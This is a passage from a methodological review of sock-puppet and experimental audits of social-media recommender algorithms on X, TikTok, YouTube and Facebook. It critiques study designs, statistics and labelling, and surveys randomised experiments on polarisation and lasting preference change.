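Toxic posts had the largest percentage increase, but they were rare in both feeds, and the increase was only 1.5 posts per hundred. It came entirely from the left-leaning personas, whose For You feeds had 80.3% more toxic posts than their Following feeds, while right-leaning personas saw no significant difference. Right-leaning posts were more common in For You for both groups, by 22.3% and 24.5%. Left-leaning posts were 17% less common in For You for right-leaning personas and about equally common in both feeds for left-leaning ones.

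These figures don't isolate the ranking algorithm's effect because, as Morosini and colleagues acknowledge, For You also includes posts from accounts that the user doesn't follow. X also influenced the baseline, the Following feed. During sign-up, GPT-4o picked the accounts to follow from a page of X's suggestions, and the agents followed only 13 more between them afterwards. A person who had built up a list of accounts over ten years might see a very different gap between the two feeds.

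The profile experiment is cleaner because the accounts differ only in the altered signal. Averaged over all personas, the signals made little difference. Two of the 18 effects (three signals times six outcomes) were significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about one. For You increased toxic posts by 0.8 percentage points more for accounts with older birth dates, and increased polarising posts by 1.6 points less for accounts in more urban states. Neither result remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

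"Little difference" here means the study detected none, and some of the confidence intervals are wide. The 95% interval for the effect of a more urban location on political posts runs from −3.9 to +0.5 points. The two feeds differ by about five points in total, so location could still have a substantial effect.

Morosini and colleagues argue that averaging across personas hides effects in opposite directions. When they estimated each persona separately, 26 of 252 effects were significant, about twice as many as expected by chance, and joint tests rejected the hypothesis that the signals had no effect on any persona. With about 15 accounts in each group, they sensibly treat this part as exploratory. One persona provides an accidental check because its "new" location was in the same state as the old one, California. The accounts' internet addresses were assigned by state, so X probably detected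 no change. Any location effect for that persona is therefore likely to be noise, and its size would help readers judge the other effects.

### Does the language model's bias cancel?

GPT-4o agents don't behave like people on X. They opened the replies to 57% of posts, liked 6% and ignored 37%. The prompt required them to react to at least one post in five, but each decision was a separate call to the model with no record of earlier ones, so the model couldn't track how often it had reacted. The time an agent spent on a post depended on how long the model took to answer, not on interest in the post.

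Morosini and colleagues reply that the agents needn't resemble people closely, because if GPT-4o's habits add the same amount to every profile's result, subtracting one result from another removes it. This is correct for a constant bias, but it fails if the platform's response to the profile depends on how the account behaves.

Suppose the percentage of political posts in a feed follows this invented rule, where *h* is the share of posts that the account reacts to and *old* is 1 for an older profile and 0 for a younger one:

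political posts = 20 + 10*h* + 4*h* × *old*

The agents reacted to about 63% of posts, so an older profile adds 4 × 0.63 = 2.5 points for them. For a person who reacts to 10% of posts, it adds 0.4 points. The 10*h* term cancels in both comparisons but the last term remains, so the audit overstates the effect of age on this person sixfold.

There is reason to expect such a term, because Morosini and colleagues explain the near-zero averages by suggesting that X's response to a signal depends on the account's behavioural profile. If it does, they measured X's response to GPT-4o's version of each persona, and X might respond differently to another model's version or to a real person. It is therefore hard to claim both that bias cancels and that effects depend on the persona. An auditor could test this by running the same personas with a second language model, or with a prompt that makes the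 agents react to far fewer posts, and checking whether the effects of the profile stay the same.

Morosini and colleagues accept that GPT-4o's habits may affect the size of the differences between the For You and Following feeds. For example, X may treat an agent that opens the replies to most posts as a user who enjoys arguments.

### Does the platform personalise for agents as it does for people?

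The design also works only if X treats the agents roughly as it treats people. Meßmer and Degeling (2023) warn in *Auditing Recommender Systems* that some recommenders may detect sock puppets and respond to them differently. Even if it goes undetected, an account run by a language model may give a recommender little to learn from.

Li, Han and Zhang (2026), in *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?*, studied Moltbook, a social network whose only users are AI agents. They tried nine methods of predicting which new forums an agent would post or comment in. Recommending the most popular forums found 2.3% of the right ones in the top ten, while a standard model that learns each user's tastes found 1.5%. More data didn't help. Among agents with at least 100 recorded interactions, that model found 0.24%, and a method based on which forums tend to share visitors found 0.84%.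 The agents' written descriptions of themselves were almost useless for prediction.

Predictions also didn't get worse as the gap between the training data and the test grew from one week to four. Predictions about people usually do get worse over time because people's tastes drift, so this result fits the idea that the agents had no evolving tastes.

However, owners set up Moltbook's agents for all sorts of tasks, and many of the agents have no stated interests. Morosini and colleagues' agents on X each judged every post from a single political standpoint, which should give X a steadier signal. Li and colleagues also had very sparse data and no human users on the same site for comparison.

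On X, left-leaning and right-leaning personas got different amounts of toxic and left-leaning content, so X must have responded to something in their behaviour or in the accounts they followed. But For You added right-leaning posts about equally for both groups. Morosini and colleagues take this to mean that the algorithm favours such posts whatever the user's politics. It could also mean that X had learned little about these new accounts and was giving them all much the same feed in the weeks after a Republican victory. The two explanations predict different results for established accounts, which the study did not include.

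Researchers can check for personalisation by comparing the feeds of accounts that share a persona with the feeds of accounts that don't. If posts overlap no more within personas than between them, the platform isn't personalising the feeds much, and a null result for age or gender is weak evidence of how it treats real users.

### Learning which actions steer a feed

An auditor can also keep the profile fixed and vary the account's actions, to find out which of them bring a certain kind of content into the feed. Le, Elmalaki and colleagues (2025), in *AutoLike*, turn this into a reinforcement-learning problem, with the learner on the user's side. The auditor picks a goal, such as sad videos about mental health. For each video on TikTok's For You page, classifiers give one score from 0 to 1 for how well it fits the topic and another for how negative it is. The learner then skips, watches,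 likes, bookmarks or reposts the video, and gets a reward that depends on the next one:

reward = 1 − (distance from the next video's scores to the goal) ÷ √2

If the goal is (1, 1) and the next video scores (0.6, 0.8), the distance is 0.45 and the reward is 0.68. The program uses Q-learning to gradually learn which actions lead to videos near the goal. This is the reverse of user tampering, because the program acts as the user and learns to change the recommender's behaviour.

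The full learner has not been run on TikTok because it would need thousands of videos for each topic, at about 30 seconds each, and TikTok's bot detection interrupted long sessions. Le and colleagues therefore used a fixed rule in their live tests: the program liked a video if the classifier's confidence passed a threshold and otherwise skipped it. The program went through at least 100 videos and continued until it had liked four of the last ten. It then skipped 50 more to test whether TikTok would keep recommending the same content. In a control run on a fresh feed, the program skipped every video.

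After about 100 videos, the run that liked pet videos had received three times as many of them as the control, and the run that liked sports videos had received twice as many of those. Liking sad videos regardless of topic made no visible difference, but the run that liked sad videos about mental health had received twice as many of them as the control by the 125th video and three times as many by the end. Le and colleagues suggest that TikTok personalises by topic more than by mood.

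The later figure is better evidence. The first phase stops as soon as four of the last ten videos match, so it tends to end on a chance cluster of matches, which inflates its final count. The 50 videos after it don't have this bias. But each topic had only one run, so a twofold difference might not reappear in a second. The control account also never liked any videos. A better control would like the same number of videos at random, to test whether the topic of the likes matters beyond the act of liking.

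With repeated runs and that control, an auditor could measure how many likes it takes to fill a feed with harmful videos and how many skips to clear them. If the full learner runs on a live platform, it will search for the fastest route to such content. Its results would show what a determined user could reach, which may be very different from what most people see.

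## How sock-puppet audits go wrong and how to check them

Two teams can audit the same recommender and reach opposite conclusions. One audit found that YouTube's recommendations in the United States lean left, while Haroon and colleagues found that they lean right. Chandio, Dar and Nithyanand (2024) point out in *How Audit Methods Impact Our Understanding of YouTube's Recommendation Systems* that the two teams differed in how they maintained their accounts, how much of each video they watched and how they chose their starting videos. YouTube may have changed between the audits, but these differences alone could also have produced the disagreement.

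### Findings that expire

In January and February 2025, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues reran audits of TikTok's For You feed for *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025). The main audit they followed had been done about three and a half years earlier by Boeker and Urman, who used bots to find out which user actions influence the feed most (*An Empirical Investigation of Personalization Factors on TikTok*, 2022).

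In each of the 17 scenarios, two new accounts ran at the same time. One was a control, and in all but the baseline scenario the other differed from it in one respect, such as liking some videos, following some creators, watching some videos for longer or connecting from another country. Each account scrolled through four sessions of 250 videos, about a day apart.

The rerun took nine person-months. The published code for the 2022 audit lacked essential parts, and the link to the code for a second audit was dead. TikTok's web pages changed several times during the work. The original bots had followed a sports event that was current at the time, so the researchers had to choose new interests.

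The results also changed. In the original audit, following a creator had the strongest effect, and watching a video for longer had about as much effect as liking it. In the rerun, watching for longer had the strongest effect. The average similarity between the feeds of two identical accounts also fell from 35% to 10%.

TikTok may have changed its recommender, but the ranking of actions also depends on how personalisation is measured. Personalised feeds should contain more niche videos, so one measure is how far the average play count falls between the first and last 125 videos. It fell by 67% for accounts that liked or followed at random, compared with 18% for their controls. For accounts that watched random videos for longer, it fell by 2%, compared with 38% for their controls. On this measure, likes and follows personalise the feed and longer watching doesn't. The result reverses when the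 measure is whether an account's hashtags become less like its control's. Similarity fell by about 2 points with longer watching and rose by 9 points with random likes.

Likes seemed to personalise the feed only when the bots liked videos on chosen topics. About 36% of videos matched the bots' chosen hashtags, but only 6% came from their chosen creators. The hashtags included "fun", "love" and "cute", so many videos would probably have matched without any personalisation.

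Mosnar and colleagues then used European data-protection law to request the data TikTok held on their accounts. The watch histories matched the bots' logs almost exactly, but the likes and follows were missing for most accounts. The same was true of ordinary accounts used only through the website, but actions taken in the mobile app appeared as expected. The recommender may therefore never have received many of the bots' likes and follows.

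If so, the account that liked random videos was effectively identical to its control, and the 9-point rise in similarity was noise. A 2-point fall for longer watching could then easily be noise too. The researchers ran four scenarios twice and found no significant differences between the repeats, but random liking was not one of the four. The share of videos with the chosen hashtags is better evidence for the effect of watching. It rose steadily when bots watched such videos for longer, and most clearly when they played them four times.

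A finding stated in the present tense without a date may be out of date. Auditors can check by running the old procedure and the new one on the same day. If the results differ, the method explains at least part of the difference. If the results match each other but not the original finding, the platform or its content has probably changed. When auditors publish every video their accounts received, others can later apply new measures to the old data.

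### Settings that drive the result

Chandio and colleagues changed one setting at a time in an audit of YouTube. They trained each puppet on 32 videos, either niche ones averaging 25,000 views or mainstream ones on the same topics averaging 5.9 million. The puppet then opened a niche or mainstream seed video and followed recommendations for ten steps. Five identical puppets took different routes from each seed, and the researchers combined their results into a tree of recommendations.

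Since identical puppets also get different recommendations, the researchers measured each effect as a difference between two differences:

effect = average difference between trees with different settings − average difference between trees with the same settings

These are the effects on the average number of views of the recommended videos:

| What the researchers changed | What stayed the same | Effect |
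|---|---|---|
| All 32 training videos | Mainstream seed | 0.84 million views |
| All 32 training videos | Niche seed | 1.82 million views |
| The seed video | Mainstream training | 1.51 million views |
| The seed video | Niche training | 2.87 million views |

Replacing one seed video had a larger effect on average than replacing the whole training history, whichever seed or training set was used. Chandio and colleagues call this a recency bias. They used only one seed of each kind, and the seeds were on different topics, so the experiment shows that the seed matters but not how much of its effect comes from popularity.

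Depth mattered even more. Recommendations averaged 13.7 million views at the first step and 6.0 million at the tenth, by which point they also came from a narrower range of channels. Published audits have claimed both that YouTube promotes popular videos and that it leads people towards niche ones. An auditor could reach the first conclusion by stopping after one step and the second by continuing for ten.

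Other settings made no significant difference. Puppets got similar recommendations whether they signed in or only kept YouTube's cookies, and whether they watched all of each training video or a tenth of it. Chandio and colleagues conclude that auditors can save money by skipping accounts and watching less. However, each comparison used only four trees per setting. When they cut viewing from 50% of each video to 25%, the 95% interval for the effect ran from −3.5 to +1.5 million views, so the true effect could be larger than the one from changing the training videos. The advice also may not apply to TikTok, where watching for longer seemed to matter.

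Since neither cookies nor viewing time had a detectable effect in these tests, the choice of seed videos is the most likely of the three explanations for the contradiction between the left-leaning and right-leaning audits. To check whether a conclusion holds beyond one seed video, an auditor can repeat a small part of the audit with several seeds, at several depths, and report the range of results.

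### Audits inside a simulated platform

When two audit settings produce different results on a live platform, an outsider can't tell which result is wrong. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2024), in *Auditing the audits*, avoided this problem by building their own platform and auditing it.

They started with real behaviour. Volunteers had installed a browser add-on that recorded their Twitter timelines, which gave the researchers 16.7 million views of tweets, along with the likes and retweets that followed. They trained a model on this data to predict whether a given user would like or retweet a given tweet. They then simulated 6,363 users based on real French accounts, using tweets from the accounts that those people followed. Each simulated user had two feeds, one in reverse-chronological order and one ranked by a simple score:

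score = probability of a like + probability of a retweet

When researchers write the ranking rule themselves, they can calculate what every user sees, so they know the true answer. They can then select the feeds an auditor with certain settings would have collected and compare the auditor's answer with the answer for the whole population. The platform is the same in both cases, so the settings must have caused any discrepancy.

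One test was how much older the tweets in the ranked feed are:

| Setting | Median age, chronological feed | Median age, ranked feed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts follow 10–100 others | 2.8 hours | 4.8 hours | 2.0 hours |
| Accounts follow a realistic number | 0.8 hours | 4.5 hours | 3.7 hours |
| Sessions of 10 tweets | 0.4 hours | 4.5 hours | 4.1 hours |
| Sessions of 50 tweets | 1.1 hours | 4.5 hours | 3.4 hours |

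An audit whose accounts follow few others understates the gap between the two feeds by almost half, because ranking has little effect when there are few tweets to choose from. If the accounts a user follows have posted 40 tweets and the user reads 30 from each feed, at least 20 must appear in both. If they have posted 1,000, the feeds might share none. Three-quarters of Twitter users follow more than 150 accounts, but the puppets in one earlier audit followed fewer than 60.

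Short sessions exaggerate the difference between the ranked and chronological feeds, because the two differ most at the top and overlap more as the user scrolls. The variety of authors was 40% lower in the ranked feed with sessions of ten tweets, but 30% lower with sessions of realistic length. The volunteers' median session was 30 tweets, and Bouchaud and Ramaciotti published the full distribution of session lengths so that auditors can copy it.

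The simulation also shows how an accurate average can suggest the wrong explanation. Across all users, tweets by far-right members of parliament appeared about 70% more often in the ranked feed, although the score has no term for politics. An auditor who saw only this average might wrongly conclude that the algorithm favours the far right. When Bouchaud and Ramaciotti grouped users by their politics, the ranked feed mostly showed each group more tweets from its own side. Far-left users saw 42% more tweets from communist members and 31% fewer from the centrist governing party. They also saw more from some far-right members, apparently because both groups are hostile to elites.

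Even the direction of an effect can depend on what the auditor counts. With the ranked feed, 10% fewer far-left users saw at least one tweet from members of the left-wing party LFI, but the total number of times far-left users saw such tweets was 34% higher.

The simulated platform is much simpler than the real one. Twitter's researchers found larger political effects on the real platform, and the simulated feeds contain nothing from accounts that a user doesn't follow. Each session is also independent of the last, so the simulation can't show how long an auditor needs to train a puppet. The simulation is useful for showing which settings distort an audit and in which direction, but its figures aren't suitable for correcting results from a live platform.

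### Accounts that behave unlike people

Zannettou, Nemes-Nemeth and colleagues argue in *Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations using Data Donations* (2023) that automated accounts lack the authenticity and diversity of real ones. The TikTok users who requested their own data and donated it to the study left most videos unfinished. But Mosnar and colleagues' standard bot watched every video to the end or for two minutes, which may look like enthusiasm for everything.

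Donated data records what people saw and did, but researchers can't control which videos a donor likes, as they can with a sock puppet. In *TikTok and the Art of Personalization*, Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) therefore combined donated data from 347 people, covering 9.2 million video views, with data from five bots that followed set rules. They estimated that TikTok chose 30–50% of videos based on a user's interests and actions.

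A crowdsourced audit runs a controlled test in real people's accounts. Juneja, Bhuiyan and Mitra (2023), in *Assessing enactment of content regulation policies*, recruited 99 people to install a browser extension for nine days. The extension ran 88 searches about the 2020 US presidential election and played 45 seed videos, following YouTube's "up next" recommendation five times from each. It did this in both the person's normal browser window and an incognito window that was not signed in. Each person served as their own control, so the difference between the windows shows the effect of a real history.

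The history had little effect on search results but a large effect on the up-next videos. Trails from seeds that supported claims of election fraud contained more misinformation than trails from neutral or opposing seeds, although the number of misinformation videos was small. Sock-puppet audits have found similar effects, so this finding doesn't depend on the artificial histories of bots. But because the extension chose the videos, Juneja and colleagues can't say how often these people would have followed such trails on their own.

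An audit's procedure can show that its puppets are unrealistic, for example if they finish every video, never ignore a recommendation or have only one interest. To find out whether this matters, an auditor can compare how often the puppets like and skip videos with the rates in data donated by real users, then check whether the puppets' feeds fall within the range of real feeds. Some questions still require real users, even if the puppets are realistic. For example, *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026), an audit of how much control TikTok users have over their feeds, notes that a control's effect may be detectable but still smaller than users expect.

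### Platforms that detect the accounts

Platforms look for automated accounts because spammers and propagandists use them. TikTok banned five of Mosnar and colleagues' bots near the end of the audit and 15 more afterwards. It banned bots in Italy so quickly that the researchers had to give up there.

Bans during an audit can bias a comparison if they affect one group more than another, because the remaining groups are no longer comparable. Most of the later bans hit bots that only watched videos and never liked or followed anything. The result of lost sessions can also be mistaken for a real effect. The feed of the bot in Germany resembled the American controls' feeds much more than the feeds of bots in other countries did. But TikTok had flagged the German bot as suspicious and it hadn't finished its four sessions, so Mosnar and colleagues suggest that the smaller number of videos may explain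 the similarity.

An auditor should report how many accounts each group lost and compare the loss rates. Morosini and colleagues did this for their accounts on X and found no evidence that losses differed between the profiles they compared.

Auditors have a harder time noticing when a platform leaves an account running but treats it differently, for example by ignoring its likes. Requesting the account's data can reveal whether the platform recorded its actions, as it did on TikTok, but not how the recommender used them. The other main check is to compare the account's feed with those of real users. Mosnar and colleagues think platforms should allow bots for legitimate research. This would prevent bans, but a platform that knows which accounts belong to auditors could show them a better feed than real users get, so auditors would still need data from real users.

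### Labels that fail on some feeds

Solarova and colleagues' audit of advertising to minors on TikTok used a vision-language model to sort thousands of videos by type of advertising. Two researchers checked a sample of 113, according to *Audit execution and evaluation methods* (2026), a report by KInIT, the Slovak institute that carried out the audit. The model's labels matched one researcher's on 102 videos and the other's on 100.

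The audit originally covered politics too, but both political accounts ended up with feeds full of AI-generated satire and videos about Pakistani politics. The model often failed on this material, and the researchers found it hard to label by hand, so they dropped the topic. A model that labels one account's feed well can therefore fail on another's.

KInIT reasons that the remaining errors were spread about evenly between the categories and so introduced no systematic bias. That doesn't follow. Suppose a model catches a fraction *s* of the videos an auditor is looking for and wrongly flags a fraction *f* of the rest. If the true share is *p*, the measured share is

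*s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)

Suppose a model correctly flags a share *s* of political videos and wrongly flags a share *f* of other videos. If *s* and *f* are the same for both groups of accounts, the measured gap between the groups is (*s* − *f*) times the true one. With *s* at 90% and *f* at 5%, a true gap of 10 points is measured as 8.5, which is too small but in the right direction. If *f* differs between the groups, the audit can find a gap where there is none. For example, suppose political videos make up 10% of both groups' feeds and *s* is 90% for both, but *f* is 2% for one group and 8% for the other, perhaps because their videos are in different languages. The measured shares are then 10.8% and 16.2%, a false gap of 5.4 points.

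Labelling errors do more damage when the labels also control the accounts. In KInIT's audits, the language model GPT-4.1 decided whether a video matched the puppet's interest, and the puppet then watched, liked and bookmarked it or skipped it. A wrong label changes what TikTok recommends next. A slow label can too, because the video keeps playing while the model decides, and TikTok may count a few seconds of a ten-second video as interest. In a related study of polarising topics, GPT-4.1 identified the topic correctly for 95–98% of test videos, but the researchers had found the relevant ones by searching for phrases such as "debunking flat-earth theory", and videos in a real feed are often less clear-cut.

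To check the model's labels, people should label a random sample from each group of accounts without seeing the model's answers. The audit should report false positive and false negative rates for each group, because a single accuracy figure can hide differences between groups.

### Counting videos instead of accounts

An audit with six accounts and 15,000 videos has a sample size of six for most purposes. Videos shown to the same account aren't independent, because the platform picks each one partly based on how the account reacted to earlier ones. An account that happens to get several gaming videos early will give more signs of interest in gaming, and will then get more gaming videos.

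*Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (2025) provides real numbers for an example. Six bots with the same interest in gaming received 14,776 videos between them:

| Bot | Videos | Share about gaming |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,835 | 53.0% |
| 2 | 2,468 | 55.2% |
| 3 | 2,813 | 55.0% |
| 4 | 1,676 | 66.0% |
| 5 | 3,031 | 64.8% |
| 6 | 2,953 | 63.7% |

Treating every video as independent gives an overall share of 59.8%, with a 95% interval from 59.0% to 60.6%. None of the six bots has a share within that range. Treating each bot as one observation gives almost the same average, 59.6%, but an interval nearly eight times as wide, from 53.5% to 65.7%.

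Bots 3 and 4 had the same interest and ran on the same days in June 2024, but their shares differ by 11 points. By a standard test on the videos, the probability of a difference this large arising by chance is less than one in a billion. If one bot had posed as a teenager and the other as an adult, an auditor using this test would have reported strong evidence of age discrimination.

KInIT's advertising audit used a test of this kind, a z-test on the proportion of ads that matched an account's interests. The audit had only three pairs of accounts, each with one minor and one adult. If either account in a pair were equally likely to have the higher figure, the same age group would have it in all three pairs one time in four, so no test based on the pairs alone could give a significant result. Solarova and colleagues may well be right about TikTok, since the effects they found were large, but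 their p-values overstate the evidence.

The remedy is to calculate one figure per account and then compare the accounts. Morosini and colleagues first average each account's daily figures. They estimate the uncertainty in their feed comparison by repeatedly resampling whole personas rather than single posts, because accounts with the same persona also tend to resemble one another. Adding accounts reduces the uncertainty much more than adding videos. With 24 gaming bots that varied as much as these six, the interval would shrink from about 6 points either side of the average to about 2.5.

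### Model-based auditing

Many of these faults are worse because each team designs its own audit from scratch and runs it once. *Model-based Algorithmic Auditing of Social Media AI Algorithms* (Srba, Pecher and colleagues, 2025) proposes that auditors share a model of social media. The model would hold statistics on who uses each platform, what content it carries and how people interact with it. An auditor would ask a question, such as whether false claims about vaccines reach some age groups more than others, and use the model to generate a representative set of users and plausible behaviour. Software would translate these into accounts and actions for a particular platform, run the audit and label the results. Auditors could then repeat the same scenario every few months, or run it on YouTube and TikTok at once.

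KInIT has built a prototype, and its *Social media model and user interaction prediction methods* (2026) shows how far the prototype is from that goal. TikTok twice rejected requests for research data, then offered limited access that didn't meet the team's needs. The team turned instead to surveys, research papers, platform reports and marketing blogs, and found the blogs the most informative. The resulting TikTok model includes figures such as an average of 21 seconds per video and 12 sessions a day.

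The content preferences of the prototype's simulated users depend only on their region, so a 20-year-old and a 60-year-old from the same region have the same tastes. A language model can play these users, but it processes each video with no memory of earlier ones, so a simulated user can't lose interest after 20 cooking videos in a row. KInIT plans to add memory. The accounts in both of its TikTok audits, however, followed a fixed rule.

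Sharing a user model would make audits easier to repeat and compare, which would help with outdated findings and arbitrary settings. But any mistake in the model would spread to every audit that uses it, so agreement between those audits would be weaker evidence than it seems. The model needs a separate test against donated data from people whose data wasn't used to build it.

### A checklist for judging an audit

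1. Find the date, country and interface. A result for TikTok's website in early 2025 may not hold for its mobile app, or for either one today.
2. Look for identical accounts running at the same time. Without several in each group, nobody can tell an effect from the platform's ordinary variation.
3. Count the accounts, not the videos. If the p-values come from thousands of videos and a handful of accounts, ignore them and look at how much the accounts differ.
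4. Ask what the auditor chose arbitrarily. The answer should survive a change of seed video, topic, depth, session length and number of accounts followed.
5. Try a second measure. If it reverses the conclusion, the auditor needs to explain why one measure suits the question better.
6. Check whether the platform recorded what the accounts did. A like that never reached the recommender can't show that likes have no effect.
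7. Compare the number of lost accounts in each group. Be wary if the report doesn't mention any losses.
8. Look for hand-checked labels from every group of accounts, with missed videos and false alarms counted separately.
9. Compare the accounts with people. Donated or crowdsourced data should show that real users behave in roughly this way and receive similar feeds.
10. See whether the code and the recommended videos are public. If they aren't, a later auditor who gets a different answer may never find out why.
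11. Read the conclusion again and cross out anything about what users want. The accounts can only show what the platform recommended.

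## Measuring preference change in real people and joining it to the tests

Audits and simulations don't measure how real people respond to a change in what they see. Viewing logs measure it poorly, because people who see many partisan videos have often gone looking for them. A randomised experiment avoids this problem because researchers assign the feeds by lottery. The groups therefore start out alike on average, and any later difference comes from the feed or from chance.

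After the treatment, most experiments measure attitudes, such as views on gun control, and some record choices, such as which video a person picks next. A lasting preference shift is harder to establish because researchers also have to test for it some time after the treatment ends.

### Slanted recommendations for 23 minutes

*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* reports four experiments with 8,883 Americans between 2021 and 2024. The researchers built a site that looked like YouTube and filled it with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage. In the first three experiments, people watched an opening video and then chose up to four more, one at a time, from sets of four recommendations. In the slanted version, three of the four recommendations took the same side as the video the person had just watched, compared with two in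 the balanced version. Sessions lasted 23 minutes on average.

The researchers measured attitudes a week before the session and immediately after it, on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). Slanted recommendations had no detectable effect on most groups. The exceptions were in one of the minimum-wage experiments, where conservatives moved 0.03 to the right and moderates who had started with a conservative video moved 0.05. The smallest effect each experiment could reliably detect was between 0.02 and 0.04, so a large immediate effect would probably have shown up.

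The slanted version raised the share of liberal videos among liberals' choices by 6 percentage points and lowered it among conservatives' choices by 12. But people choosing at random would also have shifted by about 12 points. Their first choice would match the opening video's side 75% of the time. Each later set of recommendations depends on the previous choice, so the figure falls to 62.5% for the second choice, 56% for the third and 53% for the fourth. The average is 62%, compared with 50% in the balanced version. People's choices therefore moved no further than the recommendations did, so there is no sign that their tastes changed.

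In the fourth experiment, 1,032 people watched a fixed series of minimum-wage videos. Attitudes did not differ detectably between people whose series became more extreme and those whose series stayed level. The researchers stress that their results don't rule out effects from months of viewing or effects on a small, susceptible group. They also cite a longer experiment by Haroon and colleagues on more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users, in which nudges led people to watch more balanced news without detectably changing their attitudes.

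### Switching an algorithm on and off

Around the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta tested several changes to Facebook and Instagram. They replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one, reduced reshared posts, showed less content from like-minded sources and removed political advertisements. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) describe the effects on polarisation and other political attitudes as robustly null. The chronological feed did change how much political content people saw, and it led them to use the platforms less.

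The people who switched to a chronological feed had already been using the algorithmic one, perhaps for years. If it had changed their views or the accounts they followed, switching it off might not reverse those changes. The results therefore don't rule out an effect of feed algorithms on political attitudes.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, tested both directions. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to X's algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks. Before the experiment, 76% had been using the algorithmic feed. The table compares people who switched with people who started on the same feed and stayed there, in percentage points:

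| Outcome | Switched the algorithm on | Switched the algorithm off |
|---|---|---|
| Uses X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 (not significant) |
| Gives priority to issues that Republicans stress | +4.7 | +0.9 (not significant) |
| Considers the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 (not significant) |
| Has a negative view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 (not significant) |
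| Follows at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 (not significant) |

On an index of all the policy and news questions, switching the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95% interval 0.04 to 0.21). Switching it off moved them by 0.02. The interval for that figure, calculated from the published p-value, is about −0.03 to 0.06, which rules out an effect equal and opposite to that of switching the algorithm on. Neither switch changed people's party loyalties or their affective polarisation (hostility towards the other party).

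Gauthier and colleagues infer that the algorithm has persistent effects by comparing two groups. They did not observe persistence directly, because nobody in the experiment switched the algorithm on for seven weeks and then off again, and the final survey came while people were still on their assigned feeds. The researchers acknowledge another possible explanation, that people who had chosen the chronological feed before the experiment respond differently to the algorithm.

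The accounts people followed provide more direct evidence. Among the few hundred participants whose feeds the researchers captured at the end, those who had switched the algorithm on had 60% more posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than those who had never switched. The accounts they followed would keep supplying such posts after the algorithm was turned off. But this is lasting exposure, and people can follow a new account without their tastes having changed.

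### Moving hostile posts up and down

A browser extension lets researchers rearrange a feed without the platform's cooperation. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, used one on X with 1,256 Democrats and Republicans, and *Science* published their experiment in 2025. The extension used a language model to find political posts that expressed at least four of eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices. It left feeds unchanged for three days. For the next seven days, it moved these posts down the feed for one group and added more of them for another. Each group had its own control group.

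The researchers asked people how warmly they felt towards the other party, from 0 to 100 degrees. A day after the treatment ended, people who had seen fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their controls (95% interval 0.2 to 4.1), and people who had seen more were 2.5 degrees colder than theirs (0.2 to 4.8). Piccardi and colleagues equate the size of these effects with about three years of rising hostility in the United States, but the experiment didn't test how long the effects last. The effects on anger and sadness appeared in short surveys inside the feed but not in the survey afterwards.

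In a much longer test, from September 2024 to February 2025, Stray and colleagues assigned 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X to their usual feeds or to one of five new rankings. Some rankings promoted posts that might appeal to both parties, one also demoted toxic posts, and another added news from a range of sources. Across all five, an index of affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations, and the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by about 1.5 degrees. Daily use rose by 0.32 minutes on X but fell by 0.37 on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit.

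Stray and colleagues call these changes sustainable because a platform could keep the new rankings indefinitely. Their last survey was in January, while the new rankings were still in use, so it can't show whether the effect would last if people returned to their old feeds. The extension changed only desktop feeds, so people may still have seen their usual feeds on their phones.

The two experiments used different treatments and measures, but together they suggest that effects level off. If each week of treatment had added 2.1 degrees, even 12 weeks would have produced a shift of about 25 degrees. Stray and colleagues instead found a smaller shift than Piccardi and colleagues measured after one week.

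### A test of lasting taste

None of these experiments offered people the same choice before and after treatment. A researcher could add such a test to any of them:

1. Before the experiment, ask each person to choose from several sets of posts or videos outside the platform. Use creators the person doesn't know, so that later choices don't merely reflect discovering them in the feed.
2. Randomly assign the feeds and record what each person actually sees.
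3. Repeat the choices when the treatment ends. Use matched sets if people are likely to remember the first ones, and decide at random who gets which set first.
4. Return everyone to the same kind of feed and repeat the choices a month or two later.

A difference at the third step would show that preferences had shifted, and a difference at the fourth would show that the shift had lasted. The researcher should give the choices real consequences, for example by having people watch what they pick, because people may otherwise choose what they think they ought to like.

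### When the recommender learns from the treatment

Looking at people's feeds after an experiment isn't enough, because the recommender may have learned from how they behaved during it. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes an experiment on one of China's largest short-video platforms. In spring 2022, the platform asked 28 celebrities to record short clips telling viewers to go to bed. For about a week, it raised these clips' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of users. The boost stopped for each user once one of the clips had appeared in their feed.

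Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 controls. About 18% of the treated group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the controls. During the campaign, the treated group used the app 14.75% more at night and 2.18% more overall. Eight weeks after the boost ended, their night-time use was still 3.6% higher.

In the researchers' explanation, users' tastes can stay the same. Suppose a recommender's estimate of how much a user likes celebrity videos is too low. It seldom shows them, so it collects little data that could correct the estimate. The boosted clip provides that data, and the recommender starts to show more related kinds of videos. The user watches more because the feed now suits tastes they already had.

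To test this, Luo and colleagues split consumption into two parts:

videos played = videos recommended × share of recommendations played

The first part reflects what the platform supplies, and the second how people respond. After the campaign, categories that had often appeared alongside celebrity content tended to gain a larger share of recommendations. For example, the games category's share was 3.9% higher in the treated group than among the controls, and its share of plays was 4.3% higher. The change in supply therefore accounted for about nine-tenths of the difference in its share of plays.

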